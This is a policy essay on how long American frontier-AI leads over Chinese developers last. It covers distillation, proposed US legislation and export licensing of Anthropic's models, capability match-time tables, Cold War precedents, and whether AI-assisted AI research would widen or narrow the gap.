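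Blocking requests to a model cannot stop people from selling text it has already produced. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude. Some of the sellers are American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the select committee on China, found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Fedasiuk argues that a complete ban on distillation would be unenforceable because even legitimate customers can turn the answers they receive into training data.

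American companies also have little financial reason to stop distillation, since distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and admits that doing nothing would be easier. It wants other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model, as Zhipu reportedly did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its rivals bearing the same costs, but the Zhipu case supports its point. One company's defences can still help if they force distillers to train on the outputs of a weaker model.

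### What the law forbids

American law does not clearly prohibit distillation. Companies such as Anthropic forbid it in their terms of service, but breaking those terms is mainly a contract matter, and an American company would struggle to collect damages from a firm in China. A 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, describes access to American models as an "unprotected pipeline" for intellectual property, according to *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) explains that the memo, known as NSTM-4, treats foreign distillation as a threat to national security and considers two existing laws inadequate against it on a large scale: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

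Both laws are hard to apply to distillation. A distiller with a paid account asks questions that the service exists to answer, and those answers are hard to call trade secrets when the company sells them to any customer. The case for unauthorised access is stronger if the distiller used a fake identity. Ownership is also a difficulty, because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

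The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would avoid the need for a lawsuit. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 (The Lobby) on 22 April (Congress Docket). Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

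The bill as introduced would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models, or that supply the fraudulent accounts for doing so. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. A government committee would also have to vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, but only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2026 would not trigger that vote. The bill would not make distillation a crime. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get around the chip controls.

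The executive branch already has the power to blacklist companies. Fedasiuk thinks Washington has all the legal tools it needs to sanction companies for fraud, and Bessent threatened such sanctions in July. But according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation as of October 2026. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action.

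Zhipu's record suggests that adding a company to the Entity List would have a limited effect. Zhipu was already listed when, according to Anthropic, it made 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in June and July 2026. The list restricts exports to a company, and the chip rules already deny Chinese developers the most valuable exports. A listing might still deter foreign banks, suppliers and customers from working with the company, and asset freezes would be a stronger penalty.

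Congress is also considering milder measures. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation. The guidance would help smaller American companies that can't afford to develop their own defences, but it wouldn't punish anyone.

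### The risk to American research

Under H.R. 8283's broad definition, using a model's outputs to train or improve another model is a "model extraction attack" if the user gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Critics cited by 何 object most to the terms-of-service condition, because these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A company could in effect decide who faces federal sanctions by editing its terms. The critics also worry that the government would rely on accusations from AI companies instead of evidence it has checked.

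Academic and open-weight developers have reason to worry, because they routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones. Fedasiuk warns that if American developers could offer only models that nobody can distil, two or three leading companies would gain at everyone else's expense. But the bill's penalties apply only to foreign persons, so an American university or start-up would not face sanctions under the original text. A foreign student in the United States might face them, because the bill does not define a "United States person". The bill could also affect American researchers indirectly if companies adopted its broad definition in their own enforcement.

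何 describes a narrower alternative that would define an attack as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. The law would expressly protect open-source development and safety research, and the government would publish a summary of the evidence against each company it listed. This definition would still cover most of the campaigns that Anthropic has described, which relied on fraudulent accounts. It might miss a company that only buys transcripts from someone else, as SenseTime allegedly did. Congress could cover that case by penalising companies that knowingly buy fraudulently obtained text, without imposing sanctions for ordinary breaches of contract.

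Bills on government purchasing may threaten American open-weight work more directly. Zhou explains that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would have barred the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies and any model substantially derived from those models, including through fine-tuning or distillation. An American developer that built on Qwen or DeepSeek could therefore lose military customers even if it had followed the Chinese company's licence.

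### The licence letter on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US government went much further than any of these bills. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The letter followed warnings that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyber attacks, so the government was trying to prevent misuse rather than distillation.

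Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. These partners included major American companies and government agencies (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The Commerce Department lifted the license requirement on both models within weeks of the original letter, according to Law4Startups' *US lifts Anthropic license requirements*. By 17 July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 to its customers.

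The shutdown is another reason to doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot used Fable to train Kimi K3, because Fable was unavailable for at least two of the five weeks between the two models' releases.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The House has passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think it lacks that power now. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads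 the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and didn't need to.

For Anthropic's proposal, the practical result matters more than the legal dispute. Even a company that already checked its customers' locations could not enforce a rule based on nationality without shutting out the people it was supposed to serve. A rule aimed only at Chinese companies, with months of notice, would be easier to follow. The episode also damaged trust abroad. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and advises such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so abrupt restrictions could win customers for the companies Washington wants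 to hold back.

### Holding back the strongest models

A developer can protect a model's outputs almost completely by not selling access to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing that model. Every new partner makes the model more useful but adds another possible source of leaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release.

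Holding back a model reduces the revenue its developer needs to buy chips for the next one. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Elbaum says developers release new models every four to six months, so a 30-day delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of a model's time as the newest product. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to get exclusive access to some models months before the public does, and to compensate developers for the lost sales. Without such payments, a company that waits risks losing customers and staff to rivals that release sooner.

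Delaying a model's release also conflicts with Anthropic's wish to spread American AI around the world. Withholding a model may nominally extend the American lead, but foreign customers who can't buy it may choose a Chinese model instead.

Withholding a model would extend the lead only if Chinese developers could not learn the same skills elsewhere. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos Preview had therefore protected its cyber skills for only about five months, partly because Zhipu could reportedly learn from another American company's model. To protect a skill this way, every American company with a capable enough model would have to withhold that model.

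## How long did earlier leads last, and why did they end?

Only one American lead since 2023 has clearly lasted 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of every Chinese model for 14 months from March 2023. Chinese developers matched most later American advances within one to nine months, though in some cases only on particular tests.

### Match times since 2023

The table gives the time from an American model's release to the first Chinese model that matched it. Anthropic defines the lead this way in its favourable scenario.

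| Capability | American model | First Chinese match | Months | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | GPT-4, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Step-by-step reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Competition mathematics |
| General ability | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 at most | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Long cyber attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Under 7 | Simulated company network |
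| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 | 70 separate tasks |
| Building web pages | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 | Votes on Arena |
| Agentic coding | GPT-6 Astra, after mid-July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 3 at most | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Writing exploits | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, by September 2026 | About 5 | An American developer's assessment |
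| General ability | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None confirmed by early December | 8 so far | Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) |

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models is the best-known case of a lead that ended quickly. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, with graphs showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported a score of 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and about six weeks after the full version, which OpenAI released in early December.

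OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, kept its lead longer. In Epoch AI's data, no Chinese model had scored within a point of it by mid-December 2025, eight months after its release and almost a year after OpenAI announced it. But the best Chinese model was only 1.5 points behind, well within the margin of error, so the lead may have ended by then.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of realistic agentic coding tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the rivals' scores came from a mix of public leaderboards, company reports and Moonshot's own runs. An outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, supports K3.1 Pro's score with its own measurement of 67.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

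Changing the test can reopen a gap that seemed to have closed. When K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53) (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a version that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro fell to 46 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so the gap grew from three points to 12.

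Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro to do well on the public tests, but the drop on the new index does not prove this. The new index also contains harder scientific work, where Chinese models might be weaker. Either way, a match on one popular ranking is poor evidence that a lead has ended. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied heavily on Kimi K3's first place in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website.

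*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the government tester UK AISI, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. In a multi-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has few simulated networks. Open-weight models had trailed by six to 10 months in its tests through most of 2025, so cyber leads had been getting shorter. UK AISI cautions that this trend does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it had measured.

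### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. After Kimi K3 came out in July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's general ability on 23 December, 8.6 months after the announcement, and that Z.ai would match it on 31 December, after 8.8 months. The 90% intervals for the two companies run from 6.6 to 12.5 months. The slower trend for all Chinese companies together implied a match in March 2027.

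Claims that China had matched Mythos began much earlier. In June, the Chinese security company 360 said it had developed a domestic counterpart to Mythos (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same month, ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) cited researchers who had found GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called K3 a "Mythos-level model" that had arrived months ahead of schedule.

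Government tests contradict the broader of these claims. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used to test K3, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average. K3 got further but fell well short of the best American models. The narrower claim about GLM-5.2 could still be true, because finding a flaw is a different skill from building a working attack that exploits it. Early claims have been wrong before. Baidu said in October 2023 that its Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4, but no Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index until seven months later.

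There is much better evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. An American developer judged the two about equal in September, as did Nathan Lambert in October. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October, which also points to the level reached in March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits, the skill that made it famous, lasted about five months.

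It is unclear whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview's general ability. The strongest candidate is K3.1 Pro, which beat Fable 5.1 on the older Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model that scaling01 rates about level with Mythos Preview. If that comparison holds, a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview after six and a half months. Epoch's final score for K3 was also 1.8 points higher than the one in scaling01's forecast. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, that difference would move the company's expected date for matching Mythos Preview about seven weeks earlier, from late December to early November.

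The newer index suggests the opposite. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models in cyber operations, including models that have been public for at least three months. Part of this gap is deliberate, because Moonshot removed security-related material from the training data to keep an open-weight release from advancing the most dangerous cyber skills. According to Maier, a version trained without this precaution solved 90.5% of Moonshot's internal exploit tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. Tests of the public model therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

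Thus, by early December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, no Chinese model had been shown to match it broadly. If none is shown to do so before 7 April 2027, Mythos Preview will have held a 12-month lead. Tighter chip rules could help extend the lead that long. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. scaling01's forecast was based on recent trends continuing, so it does not account for such delays.

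### How leads end without chips or copied outputs

Even perfect limits on chips and model outputs would leave other ways for a lead to end. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several of them while examining how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, considers progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of chips only difficult to reverse.

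**Published research.** Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and American and Chinese developers built their language models on it. In the simple model of the lead, keeping all new methods from Chinese developers for six months would add about three and a half months to their lag at the best-guess rate. But American companies already publish little about their best models, so today's gap probably includes much of that increase.

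**Staff who change employers.** Researchers who move take knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which promising experiments failed. In 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. California, where the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Yet such moves cannot explain most of China's progress. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, and that about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. A few moves could still matter a great deal, since Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier.

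**Open-weight releases.** American open-weight models helped Chinese developers early on. The start-up 01.AI based its 2023 Yi models on the architecture of Meta's Llama. By 2025 the best Chinese developers had little left to gain from American models. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, a score of 139.6. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released an open-weight model that scored 145.3. Chinese open-weight models now matter more, because an advance by one company can quickly help its domestic rivals. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each ended at least one of the leads in the table, which supports Gul's view that China's many challengers are harder to beat than any single company.

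A thief who copied a model's weights would almost immediately end the lead that model provided. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which a thief could copy in 28 hours at a modest 10 megabytes a second. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it. The thief would not learn from the stolen model how to build its successor, but could use it to help with the research and as an ideal teacher for distillation.

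The best-documented theft involved trade secrets, not model weights. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. Neither case gives a basis for estimating how many months of progress the thief gained. For a single model, theft could save anything from no time to the whole lead.

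A lead can shrink once competitors know that a result is possible. Competitors learned from OpenAI's graphs for o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems would repay a large investment, even though OpenAI kept the details secret. It is unclear how much time this saved DeepSeek, because its researchers were already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since autumn 2025, and suggests that progress is easier when the direction is known. But scaling01 also lists other explanations, including distillation, a focus on the skills that public tests reward, and luck.

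On Epoch's broader index, the same developers did not gain on the leader. Anthropic's models improved by 18.1 points a year, even excluding Mythos Preview, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot. If following is easier than leading, that advantage has kept Chinese companies close to the frontier but has not let them catch up.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leader has to pay for failed experiments that a follower can skip. Suppose there are ten plausible methods, only one works, and each costs $50 million to test. A leader with no clues will test 5.5 methods on average, which costs $275 million. A follower who can read how the leader did it skips the search.

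Secrecy removes much of this advantage. A follower that knows only that one of the ten methods works still has to test 5.5 of them on average, although it can raise the money more easily because it knows the search will succeed. If a leaked detail or a departing employee narrows the choice to three methods, the average falls to two tests, which cost $100 million.

The saving also shrinks if the final training run becomes more expensive relative to the search. If the search costs $275 million and the final run costs $50 million, the leader pays $325 million and a fully informed follower pays $50 million, a saving of 85%. If the final run costs $1 billion and the search still costs $275 million, the follower saves only 22%. So far final runs have made up a small part of research spending, which favours followers. This will change only if the cost of final runs grows faster than the cost of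 experiments.

Very large models may bring that change. scaling01 reports a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, and says several American companies are working on models as large as Mythos. On this view, Chinese developers have caught up with one generation of models just as American companies move to the next. A reader's comment included in Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* says that to run efficiently, a model in the class of Mythos probably needs larger groups of tightly linked chips or a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory, both of which are scarce in China.

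Moonshot has meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve its models than training a new base model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, which gained the company several months of progress on some tasks. That approach may stop working if the next American advances depend mainly on model size. The evidence that they will is thin, consisting largely of rumours about models whose developers do not publish their size.

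### The atomic monopoly and Cold War computing

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and kept its monopoly for a little over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA had judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

American officials tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium, as they now try to deny rivals advanced chips. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, sought control of the world's known supplies of high-grade ore, but Soviet geologists and occupation forces found other ore in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also had access to American knowledge. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of producing bomb material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave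 Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

This comparison makes theft look important, but it is a poor guide to how long an AI lead would last. The bomb was a fixed goal, so the American monopoly ended with the first Soviet explosion. The AI frontier keeps moving. A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview would not end the American lead, because American companies have since released stronger models. The US government also kept its bombs to itself, while AI companies sell their models to the public. Finally, the Soviet Union could mine the uranium it needed, but to make advanced chips China needs machines and materials that only a few foreign companies produce.

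Cold War limits on computing lasted much longer. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through a committee called CoCom. IBM shipped its first System/360 computers in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies copied the design for their Ryad computers, which they began producing in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM's first shipments. They could study IBM's architecture in detail but had great trouble mass-producing parts of the same quality. Smuggling continued throughout. In 1983, customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized American VAX computers on their way to the Soviet Union.

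The CoCom precedent gives some support to Anthropic's proposal, because the West kept its hardware lead for decades despite smuggling. But central planning also held back Soviet computing, and historians cannot easily separate its effect from that of the export controls. China, by contrast, has strong private technology companies, a large electronics industry and close ties to foreign suppliers. The precedent also concerns hardware, and China is likewise still years behind in making advanced chips. But its AI models are only months behind, because their developers can rent foreign chips and adopt new methods without manufacturing anything.

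### What made GPT-4's lead last

GPT-4's lead was longer than 14 months if one counts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. OpenAI spent much of the time between then and its release on safety work. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 21 months after training ended, which puts the lead within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

Chip controls probably explain little of this. The first ones took effect in October 2022, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and Nvidia could still legally sell its H800 chip to China until the rules changed a year later. It probably mattered more that most Chinese companies began seriously trying to build such models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training method.

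GPT-4 also took more compute than most followers could get at first, but this advantage disappeared quickly. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.6 points higher than GPT-4 on the index with less than a fifth as many operations.

Chinese developers are no longer unprepared, so a new 12-month lead would have to come from secret methods and from models too large for Chinese developers to train or run. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's methods secret, reportedly made the model very large and never sold it to the general public. The model's lead in writing software exploits still ended after about five months, but its lead in general ability may last until April 2027.

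## Would AI that does AI research widen the lead or shorten it?

AI that speeds up AI research would widen the American lead if American developers kept the resulting methods to themselves. If Chinese developers benefited equally, the lead would shrink when measured in months. Until July 2026, the best Chinese models were also improving at an increasing rate. The best American models have since improved much faster than before, but it is unclear how much of that came from AI-assisted research and whether Chinese developers have kept pace.

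### The compounding argument

Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A developer with more chips can run more experiments. It can also run more copies of its best model as research assistants, which write code, launch experiments and read the results. The better methods they find make the next model a stronger research assistant, and the cycle repeats.

In a slower cycle, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models both cycles. The slower one also favours the United States, whose leading AI companies earn far more than China's.

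The lead grows, however, only if the leader's effective compute grows by a larger percentage each year than the follower's. A developer with 11 times its rival's compute will find more methods. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader may need all that extra research just to improve at the same rate as a follower that still has easier ones to find.

### How much research AI does already

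The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The hours are the time a person would need.

| Developer | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | Success on research tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
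| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The two companies measure different things. OpenAI counts the shorter tasks as successes only if agents finish them unaided, while Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

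OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers told OpenAI that the agents had poor judgement about research. Of the ideas they discussed, the researchers credited people with those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

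These figures don't show how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

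That attribution is a guess, since METR could not run a controlled experiment. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled in April 2024, when agents could do little research, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Staff estimates of their own productivity are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that people find hard to answer accurately.

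The evidence on Chinese developers is indirect. Kimi K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is close to those of American models from February and March 2026. A Chinese company using K3 for research in July may therefore have had assistants about as good as OpenAI's in March, which finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI may have been using stronger unreleased models by then, in which case K3 was further behind.

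Chinese models also improved faster in 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the best Chinese score rose 8.5 points between January 2025 and January 2026, from DeepSeek-R1's 139.7 to Kimi K2.5's 148.2. It then rose 9.1 points in less than six months, to K3's 157.3. The Chinese pace more than doubled, while the American pace increased by about a quarter over the same periods. Even if K3's score is at the bottom of Epoch's range, the Chinese pace rose by about two-thirds. Distillation or more reinforcement learning could explain this as well as AI-assisted research could, but it is evidence against the idea that only the leader is speeding up.

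### Two cases

The lag formula, t = ln R / ln g, shows that the lead depends heavily on who benefits from AI that does AI research. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, both within the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and an 11-fold compute advantage gives a lead of 11 months. If AI that does AI research raised the improvement in methods to about elevenfold a year, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year.

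| Who speeds up | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Lag at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5-fold | 13.5-fold | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Both | 50-fold | 50-fold | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Only the leader | 50-fold | 13.5-fold | 11 months | 17 months | 23 months |

If both sides speed up, the capability gap between them stays the same, but the follower takes less time to reach the leader's current level. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI, so an 11-fold advantage is worth about 16 points whether progress is fast or slow. At the faster rate, the follower would improve as much in seven months as it would in 11 months at the slower rate.

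If only the leader speeds up, its advantage in effective compute grows 3.7-fold a year, from 11 times the follower's to 41 times after one year and 151 times after two. Each year adds six months to the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The time since the leader was at the follower's current level grows more slowly, and is only about 15 months after two years.

The third case closely resembles Anthropic's favourable scenario, with a lead of almost two years that is still growing. But it assumes that American developers keep every additional gain in methods secret for two years and that Chinese developers get no extra speed from their own AI. If Chinese developers instead learned each new method a year late, the lead would level off at just under 15 months.

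### Secrecy

American companies already treat information about AI-assisted research as valuable to competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy helps protect the lead but also prevents outsiders from checking how fast the lead is growing.

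Some gains will be hard to keep exclusive even if nobody leaks them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently. A Chinese developer's agents can look for the same improvements, because they need only a program to speed up and a test of whether it got faster. New model designs are harder to evaluate and so harder to rediscover, but AI is likely to contribute less to them.

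Leaked methods might also be of little use to a developer without enough chips. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better methods don't help a developer until it has enough training compute to use them. A follower that knew every American method would still have to wait for its compute to grow 11-fold, which takes 19 months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Real methods probably fall between this extreme and the simple model, in which a new method helps every developer equally.

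### Are experiments or ideas the bottleneck?

AI that does research speeds up progress only if more thinking can make up for a limited number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity near zero means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a firm with ten lorries and ten drivers gains nothing by hiring more drivers.

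In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, compute and research labour were strong substitutes. When they allowed for frontier experiments becoming larger, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero. They had little data on research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Anthropic's argument contains a tension. The more discoveries depend on large experiments, the better a chip advantage protects the lead, but the less AI systems that do research can speed up progress. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, effective compute would keep growing about 13.5-fold a year, and an 11-fold advantage would still be worth about 11 months. For the lead to grow, AI labour must substitute for experiments well enough to speed up the leader, but not so well that a follower can use it to make up for having fewer chips.

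OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the record does not show how much AI agents contributed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests several ways around a shortage of compute, including better predictions from small experiments and research that needs no experiments. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have the fewest chips to spare.

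### Diminishing returns

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Suppose a one-point gain on the ECI makes research 15% more productive. Methods then eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point. If the productivity gain is below 15%, each round adds less than the one before.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9% a point. At that rate, extra chips that raised the index by one point would eventually raise it by about 2.4 points in total. If neither side learned from the other, the cycle would more than double the distance created by a chip advantage, but not make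 it grow forever.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the benefit per point is rising. The 15% threshold assumes that methods improve threefold a year. At the tenfold rate that Anson Ho guessed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But the tenfold rate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation, which would then predict that the frontier gains about 25 points a year. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, closer to the 17 predicted by the threefold rate.

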